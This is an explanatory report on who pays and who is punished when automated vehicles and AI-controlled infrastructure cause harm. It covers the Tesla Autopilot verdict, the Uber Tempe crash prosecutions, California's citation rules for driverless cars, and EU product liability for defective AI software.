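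The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replies that none of these features was standard in 2019 and that no car on sale then would have prevented the crash. It adds that cars that brake for hazards outside their lane would also brake for dangers that do not exist, causing rear-end collisions. Its best argument concerns incentives. The plaintiffs said that cars with driver assistance needed these features, not that every car did, so Tesla might have reduced its liability by leaving out Autopilot, even if Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes.

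That is a real drawback, but McGee would have had no reason to think he could look away in a car without Autopilot. The argument about industry standards is weaker. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a Cadillac with a system that worked only on mapped, divided highways and used a camera to check the driver's attention. After the 2016 Autopilot crash in Florida, the NTSB had also urged carmakers to limit such systems to suitable roads.

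The automatic braking theory seems the weakest of the plaintiffs' three, because McGee was pressing the accelerator and a car that overrides its driver creates other dangers. No one can be sure, either, that he would have left the phone on the floor if he had been unable to turn on Autopilot.

### The missing crash data

Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher then recovered it. In October 2025 the judge penalised Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

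The plaintiffs won this dispute because they had a specialist who could find the data. A family with a smaller claim might have accepted Tesla's answer. In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that allows judges to order manufacturers and others who control driving data to produce true and complete records. Such orders still depend on companies being honest about what data they hold.

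### From $129 million to $243 million

In August 2025 the jury assessed the victims' losses at about $129 million and found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla owes the full punitive award because the jury imposed it for Tesla's own conduct.

| | Full award | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
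| Compensation to Angulo | About $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | About $329 million | About $243 million |

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. In February 2026 she refused, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

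In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia joined the case on Tesla's side. They want the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. Florida generally caps these at three times the compensation, but the two sides disagree about which figure to multiply. Judge Bloom used the full $129 million in compensation, which makes the cap about $387 million. The attorneys general and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce would use only Tesla's share, $42.57 million. The cap would then be $127.71 million, and Tesla would owe a total of about $170 million.

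The Chamber points out that Judge Bloom's method could expose a company that was 1% responsible for a $1 million loss to $3 million in punitive damages, or 300 times its share of the compensation. It also cites a 2023 Florida Supreme Court decision that used the reduced compensation figure when judging whether punitive damages were out of proportion. This argument is probably Tesla's best chance of cutting the award.

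Tesla's supporters also argue that it should owe no punitive damages. In 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to let another plaintiff seek them over a similar Autopilot crash, because the system met industry standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. That decision may help Tesla avoid punitive damages, but it would not remove the compensatory damages.

### When the driver cannot pay

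Suppose a bystander's losses come to $10 million. A court finds the driver of a Level 2 car two-thirds at fault and the carmaker one-third. The driver has $100,000 of insurance and no other assets, while the carmaker can pay whatever the court orders.

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The carmaker pays $3,333,333 and the driver's insurer pays $100,000, so the victim collects about $3.43 million. Under joint liability, the victim can collect the whole $10 million from the carmaker. The carmaker may then claim the driver's share from the driver, but it will recover only the $100,000 of insurance.

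A rule that makes an operating company pay first can also give the victim the full sum. Suppose the car belongs to a robotaxi company, and the careless driver is a freelancer who operates it remotely and has the same $100,000 of insurance. The company pays the victim $10 million, then recovers a third from the manufacturer and $100,000 from the driver's insurer.

| | Several liability | Joint liability | Operating company pays first |
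|---|---|---|---|
| Victim receives | $3,433,333 | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Driver's insurer bears | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Manufacturer bears | $3,333,333 | $9,900,000 | $3,333,333 |
| Operating company bears | – | – | $6,566,667 |
| Victim bears | $6,566,667 | $0 | $0 |

All three rules leave the same shortfall of $6,566,667, because the driver cannot pay it. Joint liability makes a carmaker that was one-third at fault bear 99% of the loss. Several liability seems harsher, because it leaves 66% of the loss with a victim who did nothing wrong. Unlike the victim, a large company can insure against the risk and spread the cost across every car it sells.

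Some states compromise. Texas generally imposes joint liability only on a defendant who is more than half to blame, so the carmaker in this example would owe only its one-third share of the damages.

None of these rules helps if the company can't pay either. Greenberg Traurig reports that California, Nevada and Arizona require at least $5 million of insurance for driverless testing. If the carmaker had a $5 million policy and no other assets, the victim would collect only $5.1 million, even under joint liability.

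*Benavides* had the same problem on a larger scale. McGee's share of the compensation was about $86 million, which few private drivers could pay. If the appeals court removed only the punitive damages, the plaintiffs would get $42.57 million from Tesla, plus whatever McGee paid in his settlement, toward losses of $129 million.

### Leaving it to the courts

Missouri's legislature considered two bills in 2026 that would assign liability for autonomous vehicles, covering product defects and careless operation. Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank, opposed their liability provisions. It argued that courts can adapt existing law to automated driving and that nobody has yet shown this law to be inadequate. Dozens of states have allowed such vehicles on their roads without special liability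 rules. If lawsuits reveal a gap, legislators can fix it then, whereas a rule written too early might create uncertainty and slow a technology that saves lives.

History gives this argument some support. In 1993 many people thought that systems such as adaptive cruise control would be uninsurable unless the law limited liability, according to *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, from the transport newsletter Changing Lanes. Carmakers sold these systems for the next 25 years without that protection. Ordinary lawsuits such as the Tesla case also bring out evidence that might stay hidden if an insurer paid quickly.

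The think tank's safety evidence is less relevant. The think tank cites a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. That is a good reason to let the cars operate, but it does not show that the people they still injure can collect what they are owed.

The testimony also barely addresses delay. The *Benavides* plaintiffs waited more than six years for a verdict, and the appeal was still pending a year later. Most injured people would have to settle long before then. Later victims also learn little about how a court would apply the law from private settlements, such as the $8 million to $12 million Cruise reportedly paid the pedestrian its car dragged.

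### Britain makes the insurer pay first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim has to show that the vehicle caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.

The person in the driving seat can claim too, which matters because ordinary liability insurance covers the people a driver injures but usually not the driver. The Chinese newspaper report *道交法修订草案迎审议* (涂, 2026) describes the same gap in China, where insurance specialists are asking how to protect drivers injured by the system.

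The British law has exceptions. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the vehicle if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting it drive itself when this was inappropriate. A policy can also exclude or limit cover for an owner who makes forbidden changes to the software or fails to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. Even then, the insurer generally has to pay an injured pedestrian, but it may be able to recover the money from the owner. The insurer can pay less if the pedestrian was partly to blame.

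British motor policies must cover injuries to other people without a financial limit, so the victim in the example would receive the full $10 million. After settling the claim, the insurer can seek repayment from anyone else liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. If the manufacturer was one-third responsible, the insurer could recover $3.33 million. Other motorists would eventually pay the remaining $6.67 million through their premiums.

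The main advantage is that victims deal with the same insurer whether a careless person or the car was driving, so they no longer have to pursue two companies that blame each other after a late takeover request. They may still need the log, because a human driver owes nothing unless they were careless.

The weakness is in the second stage, when the insurer tries to recover its payment from the manufacturer. An insurer that has paid £40,000 for a broken leg may decide that proving a software defect would cost more than it could recover. Motorists then pay for the manufacturer's mistake. Insurers could reduce this problem by combining claims about the same fault, if manufacturers share the data.

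The risk is also hard to price. Specialists quoted by 涂 say that insurers have too little experience with Level 3 automation and above, that risks vary between software versions, and that much of the data from disputed crashes never reaches insurers. British insurers could misjudge their premiums for the same reasons. The law has had no practical effect yet because the government has not authorised any vehicle as self-driving under the newer British scheme.

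### Shanghai makes the operating company pay first

Pudong, a district of Shanghai, has had a different rule since February 2023. The Shanghai People's Congress's *Provisions of Pudong New Area of Shanghai Municipality* (2022) covers vehicles with no driver or safety officer inside, on roads the city has designated. After a crash, the traffic police determine liability under ordinary traffic law. If the vehicle's side is liable, the company that the vehicle belongs to must first compensate the victim and may then recover the money from the developer of the driving system, the vehicle's manufacturer or an equipment supplier.

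The company must carry compulsory accident insurance and cover for any passengers. Within two hours of an accident, it must also upload video of at least the preceding 90 seconds, so the police have evidence before the company and its suppliers start to dispute liability.

The pay-first rule is narrower than joint liability. If a human driver in another car caused two-thirds of a crash, the rule would not make the robotaxi company pay that driver's share. The victim could collect in full from the company only if the fault lay on the robotaxi's side, as in the example of the freelance remote driver.

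The case for the rule is that the operating company can write repayment terms into its contracts with suppliers, and an injured pedestrian cannot be expected to know whether a camera or the braking software failed. If a sensor supplier goes bankrupt, the operating company bears the loss, which is reasonable because it chose the supplier.

In a 2012 law review article, Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor warned that strict liability for manufacturers could make small companies uninsurable and entrench the largest ones. Changing Lanes replies that a predictable duty is easier to insure than the risk of a $243 million verdict. That argument is convincing for ordinary injuries, but a pay-first rule does not by itself prevent punitive damages, so a small company in Florida could face them on top of the payments the rule requires.

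CleanTechnica's *China’s Most Updated Autonomous Driving Framework* describes a similar pay-first rule in Shanghai's testing measures. The city issued new measures in October 2026, so claimants would need to check whether they keep the rule.

Elsewhere in China, a bystander hit by a car with driver assistance would be in a weaker position. Under the Supreme People's Court's opinion, a victim may claim against both the driver and the manufacturer or seller when a defect and a careless driver cause the same harm. But the opinion relies on an article of the Civil Code that generally makes each party liable only for its own share of the damages. The victim in the $10 million example could therefore face much the same shortfall as in Florida.

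Making the operating company pay first works better for driverless fleets, as long as regulators require enough insurance. The British approach works better for privately owned cars, because owners cannot inspect the software or negotiate with its suppliers. Both approaches still need ordinary fault and product liability law to decide who pays in the end.

### Companies that accept liability

A company could also promise to pay. Changing Lanes compares three that have taken different positions.

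Waymo accepts responsibility for its driving system wherever it operates, including in Austin and Atlanta, where Uber manages the fleet. Tesla tells drivers in the manual for its supervised system that they are responsible for the car's speed and control at all times. Tesla's purchase agreement also sends customers' disputes to private arbitration and bars customers from joining class actions.

In 2022, Mercedes-Benz executives told a car magazine that the company would accept legal responsibility while Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, was driving. This seemed to go further than Tesla, but the American subscription terms, last updated in March 2024, required the customer's insurance to pay first and limited the company's liability for negligence and product claims. The safety researcher Philip Koopman concluded that Mercedes had accepted only the liability for defects that the law already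 imposed on it.

Changing Lanes argues that a manufacturer's willingness to accept liability is an easy test of its confidence in its own system. The test has some merit, but using it to compare Waymo with Mercedes is not quite fair. Waymo maintains its cars and its passengers never drive, so it would have trouble blaming anyone else, whereas Mercedes sells cars to people who may neglect the tyres or ignore a request to take over driving. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin would be a better comparison with Waymo, but Tesla has not publicly disclosed how it insures the service.

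The newsletter suggests that states should give permits only to companies that accept full liability while their systems are driving. That condition would be much more useful than a statement to a magazine. The permits Texas introduced in May 2026 require insurance or proof that a company can cover its own losses, but they do not expressly require companies to accept liability. Contract terms that protect a manufacturer against claims by its customers give it little protection against claims by a pedestrian, who never signed the contract.

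### What Congress might change

The United States has no federal law that assigns liability for self-driving crashes. The main bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require manufacturers to submit detailed arguments that their vehicles are safe, and would override conflicting state bans on manufacturing them. It passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11. In May it was still before the Energy and Commerce Committee, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig expected changes. The version then under discussion would not create new liability rules, and companies that met its safety requirements could still be sued. The Stay in Your Lane Act, which two Democratic senators introduced in December 2025, focuses more on operating limits.

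Other proposals would affect victims more directly. *Uber and Lyft Want Congress to Let Them Off the Hook* (Short, 2026) reports that the two companies have lobbied Congress to include broad immunity in the next federal transport bill. If the immunity covered robotaxis booked through their apps, an injured passenger could be unable to recover damages from one of the companies best able to pay. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

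Federal safety rules can also block lawsuits even when they don't mention liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a driver could not sue over a missing airbag, because a federal rule had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints. The Trump administration is working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). If those rules deliberately gave companies a choice of ways to monitor drivers or limit where a system works, a manufacturer might argue that a jury could not hold it liable for the option it chose. Congress could prevent that dispute by stating that the new rules are a minimum and do not bar state-law claims.

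## Punishing individuals and companies after a vehicle crash

Paying a victim does not settle whether anyone deserves punishment. In the $10 million example, the careless driver's insurer would pay the same $100,000 whether he had been watching a film or had misjudged a junction, but a prosecutor would probably take an interest only if the driver had been watching a film.

### What prosecutors have to prove

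A conviction for killing someone requires a guilty act, a guilty state of mind and a causal link between the act and the death. Few people kill with a car on purpose, so most cases depend on recklessness or negligence. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), a book chapter on self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, takes its definitions from the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on. A reckless person knowingly ignores a substantial risk, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk they should have noticed. Under the code, a reckless killing is manslaughter and a negligent one is the lesser crime of negligent homicide.

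Criminal negligence has to be much worse than the carelessness that supports a claim for damages. A fleet manager who reads a report of failing brakes and sends the van out anyway is reckless. A manager who never opens the brake reports may be criminally negligent, but one who misreads a single line probably is not.

Prosecutors must prove much the same causal link as someone suing for negligence, and an unforeseeable event can break that link. In the chapter's example, a self-driving car obeys every rule but hits a pedestrian who unexpectedly slips and falls into the road, so the programmer does not legally cause the injury.

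### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was supervising a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. The car had been driving itself around a test route in Tempe, Arizona, for about 19 minutes. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car detects Herzberg while travelling at about 45 mph |
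| 1.2 seconds | The system determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 second | Vasquez looks back at the road |
| 0.2 seconds | An alert sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph and kills her |

The car tracked Herzberg until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and restarted its prediction. Smart Cities Dive reported that the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then it could no longer avoid her, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, leaving that to the supervisor. Uber had also switched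 off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its system was driving.

A camera inside the car showed Vasquez looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB found that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The car was travelling at 45 mph and was about 110 metres from Herzberg when it detected her. A driver who took the average 2.72 seconds to respond and then braked hard would have stopped in about 84 metres, before reaching her. That assumes a human could have seen her in the dark as early as the sensors did.

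The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its supervisors and lack of measures against their complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's light oversight of testing also contributed.

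These findings do not establish guilt. The board investigates to prevent accidents, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

### A plea without a trial

In 2020, prosecutors in Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Police said she had been streaming a television talent show, while her lawyers said she was only listening to it. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

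Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Unlike homicide, it does not require proof that the defendant caused a death. The plea therefore let both sides avoid a trial over how much Uber's software had contributed to the death, and no court has ruled on that question.

### A Tesla driver in Gardena

Drivers of ordinary cars with driver assistance can face similar charges. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when it left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed both people in the Civic, Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. A Tesla engineer testified that Riad had a hand on the wheel, but data from the car showed he had not braked in the six minutes before the crash.

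Prosecutors charged the driver with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, which means he accepted conviction without admitting guilt, and received two years' probation in 2023.

Causation was simpler than in Tempe because the law treated Riad as the driver throughout. Autopilot might explain why he failed to brake, but he still had a duty to stop at the red light. In the hypothetical motorway crash, the person who was reading would have a much better defence, even without British-style immunity, because the Level 3 system allowed them to stop watching and they responded within the time it gave them.

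### Could a programmer be guilty?

A programmer may write code years before it causes a fatal crash. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* argues that the programmer can still be guilty, and proposes holding programmers responsible for risks that they could understand and foresee, and that fell within their job.

The risk in Tempe was easy to foresee, since people often cross roads away from crosswalks. But an engineer could reply that everyone expected an experimental system to fail, that Uber had put a supervisor in the car for this reason, and that somebody else had approved testing on public roads. This reply would be strong for an engineer who had reported the weakness to managers, but much weaker for one who had hidden failed tests, because the people approving the car would have relied on false information.

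The same approach would usually protect a programmer from blame for mistakes by the people who label training images, or for faulty data sent by another car. The chapter also suggests that designing the dashboard falls outside a programmer's job, so someone else would be responsible for an alert that came too late. Blame for hacking is less clear. If researchers had already shown that stickers on road signs could confuse a car's cameras, a programmer in charge of security might have had a duty to guard against such an attack.

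Holding people guilty only for failures in their own jobs is fair to them, but it could leave nobody guilty in a large company. One engineer classifies objects, another predicts their paths and a third decides when to brake, and each may have done acceptable work on a system that was dangerous as a whole. Individual guilt is even harder to prove when the system learned the behaviour that caused the crash, because the programmer may not have been able to foresee it. Prosecutors should therefore look for someone who knew how the parts would work together and had the power to keep the car off the road, usually a manager.

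### Why Uber was not prosecuted

Uber's managers had made several decisions that left Vasquez as almost the only protection against a software error. The company had cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one. It could review video of its supervisors at work but rarely did. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager, warned executives by email that test cars were being damaged nearly every other day.

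A warning like that can help prove recklessness, because the recipient can no longer claim they did not know about the risk. Causation would still be difficult to prove. The second employee had mainly logged data, so a defence lawyer could argue that they would not have seen Herzberg either. But they might well have told Vasquez to put her phone away.

The Maricopa County prosecutor had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, so the office passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a potential conflict of interest. In March 2019 the Yavapai County attorney, Sheila Polk, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She did not explain her reasons in detail in her letter.

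One likely obstacle is that Arizona generally convicts a company of a serious crime only if its directors or senior managers committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated the conduct. Vasquez's use of her phone would not have been enough to convict Uber unless senior managers had tolerated such behaviour. The timing did not help either, because Polk made her decision eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors do not have to wait for the NTSB, but when a company's management is in question, they would do well to reconsider their decision once it reports.

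British prosecutors can also charge a company under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. A company is guilty if the way it managed its activities caused a death and amounted to a gross breach of its duty of care. Senior management must have played a substantial part in that breach, but prosecutors do not have to find one manager with a guilty state of mind. They could combine several failures, such as the missing second employee, the unwatched video and the disabled brakes. The penalty is an unlimited fine, so nobody goes to prison for the company's offence.

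### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which blame falls on the nearest human, who had little control over the machine. The person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that the system had commanded a valve to close, but the valve was stuck open. Early accounts stressed the control-room staff's mistakes, though the misleading panel had caused some of them.

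The natural reply is that supervisors accept a duty and can breach it. A lifeguard who watches television on duty has no excuse, even if a whole summer can pass without a rescue. Vasquez had taken a paid job watching the road, and the NTSB ruled out tiredness, intoxication and lack of experience as factors. She is a poor example of a human with no control because she could probably have prevented the death by paying attention.

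But the board also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber had not done enough to counter. Elish's argument is therefore more convincing about who escaped blame than about whether Vasquez deserved any. The only person convicted had less influence over the system's design than anyone else involved. The remedy is to investigate the managers just as seriously rather than excuse every supervisor.

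A court can tell whether a supervisor deserves blame or is just absorbing it for the system by asking what the supervisor chose to do. Supervisors choose to pick up a phone, but decades of vigilance studies have shown that people notice less after half an hour of monotony, mostly not by choice. A remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car in Texas that a school bus was not loading children. Even if the car had hit a child, a single wrong answer like this would rarely be bad enough for a homicide charge. A company that gave its assistants two seconds per query would be a better target for prosecution.

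### Tickets for cars without drivers

When nobody inside the car is supervising it, police may have no one to punish even for a minor offence. In 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but did not issue a ticket, because their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", Cheddar reported.

California had already passed a law to close this gap, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024. Under that law, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance since July 1, 2026. The officer addresses it to the manufacturer, even if a remote assistant contributed to the mistake. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves it with the car's registration papers or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene.

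The manufacturer must send the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving seemed dangerous. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

The notice must confirm that the self-driving system was on and state the alleged violation, date, time, place and number plate. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department can then demand video, sensor readings and the steering and braking commands. Unlike a normal ticket, these records could show whether a car ran a red light because it failed to detect the light or because it miscalculated its stopping distance.

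The process relies on the accused company to pass the notice to the DMV, which is its weak point. Police must also send the DMV a copy if they issue the notice without stopping the car, but not if they issue it after a traffic stop. In that case, the California State Assembly could not tell how an officer would check that the notice had arrived. Requiring police to send a copy every time would fix this with little extra work.

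A notice carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose their licence. According to The Washington Times (2026), the DMV says it will investigate each notice and may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a manufacturer that cannot fix the problem. The law also lets emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area. Companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes, and a company that breaks such an order can also face action against its permit, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

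### Waymo's ban from California freeways

There is little public information about how many notices police have issued or what the DMV has done with them. The DMV's clearest use of its new powers came on November 11, 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. On November 5, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and on November 6 another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). To explain the ban, it cited the cars' repeated entry into construction zones and did not mention any notice of noncompliance.

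Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen such incursions. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, after the November order it also left freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. To return, it must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

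Before April 2026 the DMV could not have imposed such a narrow restriction. It could formally only suspend or revoke a permit, and had done so to just two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise, according to the California State Assembly. When Cruise cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. Now it can limit a company's area, hours or fleet size, or require a test driver in the car. Regulators are more likely to use a power that does not shut down the whole business.

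### Fines, permits and prosecution

| Sanction | Whom it deters | Whom it can wrongly punish |
|---|---|---|
| Small fine on the company | Companies with few cars and little money | A company whose car broke a rule to avoid a crash |
| Permit restriction or suspension | Executives and investors | Employees and passengers who did nothing wrong |
| Prosecution of the supervisor | People tempted to use a phone or ignore an alert | Someone who could not have prevented the crash |
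| Prosecution of a manager | People who decide on staffing, testing and launch dates | A manager whose staff hid the danger |

Small fines probably have little effect on a large company. Waymo's parking tickets in San Francisco rose from 589 in 2024 to 4,178 in 2025, with another 4,131 by July 19, 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). Fines since the start of 2025 came to nearly $1 million, or about $120 a ticket. Waymo's service also grew a great deal over this time, so the rise does not prove that its parking got worse, but it suggests that the company can treat such fines as a running cost.

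The safety researcher Philip Koopman told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that even a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that the argument that recording violations is enough has some validity. A record of violations lets a regulator spot a pattern. The DMV would put more pressure on companies by publishing each one's notices per million miles, so that passengers and insurers could compare them.

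Losing a permit hurts a company far more, as Cruise found, but suspension is a blunt penalty. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death, and two months later Uber closed its Arizona programme and laid off about 300 people, most of them test drivers. A freeway ban is more targeted, though it may lead some passengers to use cars with human drivers instead. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles, so a long ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. But that figure covers all its driving and is weak evidence of how safe its cars are around road crews.

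Prosecuting supervisors can discourage deliberate choices such as watching a show, but it can't keep someone alert through hours of uneventful driving. It also doesn't fix bad software, because the company can just hire another supervisor. Permit restrictions work better for software faults because they stay in place until the company fixes the faults. Prosecution makes sense for people who knew of a serious danger and could have removed it. An Uber manager who expected to face the same charge as Vasquez would have had a good reason to keep a second person in the car.

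## Paying for harm when automated infrastructure fails

A power grid failure can injure a few people and cost thousands of others money on the same day. Suppose that in 2027 an EU utility with 40,000 electricity customers buys an AI to adjust the voltage at its substations. One morning the AI's supplier installs a faulty update. The AI misreads a sensor and raises the voltage so far that a fire starts in a flat and burns two people. Protective equipment then cuts the power, and engineers need 18 hours to restore it.

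The losses come to $20 million, most of it suffered by businesses.

| Loss | Amount | Does EU product liability law cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries to the two residents | $2 million | Yes |
| Damage to homes and household appliances | $1 million | Yes |
| Damage to business equipment and stock | $3 million | No |
| Lost business income | $14 million | No |

### Injury, property and lost income

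EU product liability law lets people claim for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property unless they use it only for work. They can also claim for income they lose as a result. If one of the injured residents is a plumber who can't work for three months, she can claim her lost earnings, but the café downstairs can't claim for income it lost only because it had no electricity.

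Lawyers call the café's loss pure economic loss, and many legal systems restrict claims for it. In *Spartan Steel v Martin*, an English case from 1972, a contractor cut a cable and left a factory without power for more than 14 hours. The court awarded the factory £368 for metal that spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It refused another £1,767 for metal the factory could have processed if the power had stayed on.

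The restriction is hard on the factory, but without it one careless digger could face claims from every business in a city. Businesses also know better than the utility what an outage would cost them, and can buy insurance or a generator.

People who delegate financial decisions to AI face the same gap. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear any losses from its AI agent, and that the EU's rules do not cover lost money.

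### Who made the defective product?

Those rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old rules stopped covering products released from that day, so neither set of rules would have covered a product released on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

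Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Januschewsky notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product under the old rules. The new directive expressly includes software and electricity.

The residents can therefore probably claim against both the AI's supplier, which made the software, and the utility, which may count as the producer of the electricity. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that Enedis, a French grid company, was a producer of electricity because it changed the voltage before delivery. The utility would also count as the software's manufacturer if it had developed the AI itself or substantially modified it without the supplier's involvement.

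Someone harmed by the outage rather than the surge, such as a patient whose home ventilator stopped, would have a weaker claim against the utility, because it is doubtful whether electricity that never arrived can be defective. The patient could still claim against the AI's supplier.

If both companies are liable for the fire, the residents can collect the full $3 million from either. If the supplier is outside the EU, they can also claim against the importer. Neither contracts nor national law may limit what the companies owe the residents. German law previously capped a producer's liability for injuries from the same defect at €85 million, so this is a significant change for infrastructure, where one fault can injure many people.

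The German industry federation BDI (2026) objected to ending liability caps, covering software and easing the rules on proof. It fears more legal uncertainty and abusive claims. A cap would leave the most seriously injured people short of money after the worst accidents, though the concern about unlimited liability is understandable, since insurance always has a limit.

### Updates, hackers and systems that learn

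A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after it released the product. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control, so the supplier in the example could not escape liability by showing that its AI was safe when the utility bought it.

The defence is also unavailable if the manufacturer fails to supply a security update needed to keep the product safe. If hackers had raised the voltage through a flaw that the supplier knew about and had not fixed, the supplier would owe the residents full compensation, even though the hackers also caused the harm. If the supplier had offered an update and the utility had not installed it, the supplier would probably not be liable, and the residents would have to rely on their claim against the utility.

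The residents may find it easier to show when a supplier learned of a flaw. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026).

The preamble to the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explains that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. This would help the family in the Law Commission's example, in which a robot injures an infant and no one can find out why.

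But the manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. AI suppliers will probably argue that this defence covers many of their systems' failures. Courts should be sceptical, because engineers already know that learned systems can fail in unfamiliar conditions, even if they cannot predict each failure. Countries may exclude the defence. Covington (2025) reports that Finland's draft law does so, while Germany, the Netherlands and several other countries keep it.

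The time limits suit phones better than power grid equipment such as a substation controller, which might run for 30 years. An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, but the right to compensation expires ten years after the product's release. An ordinary update does not restart the ten years, but a substantial modification does, including one that results from the AI's own learning.

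### Proving the defect

The residents first present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, such as the fire service's report and readings from their electricity meter. The court must then order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. That could include the test results for the update and the AI's log. The court can require the supplier to present the data in an understandable form, and can limit who sees the supplier's trade secrets.

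In some situations the court must presume a missing part of the case unless the supplier disproves it.

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The supplier fails to disclose evidence it has to produce | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm | The product was defective |
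| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
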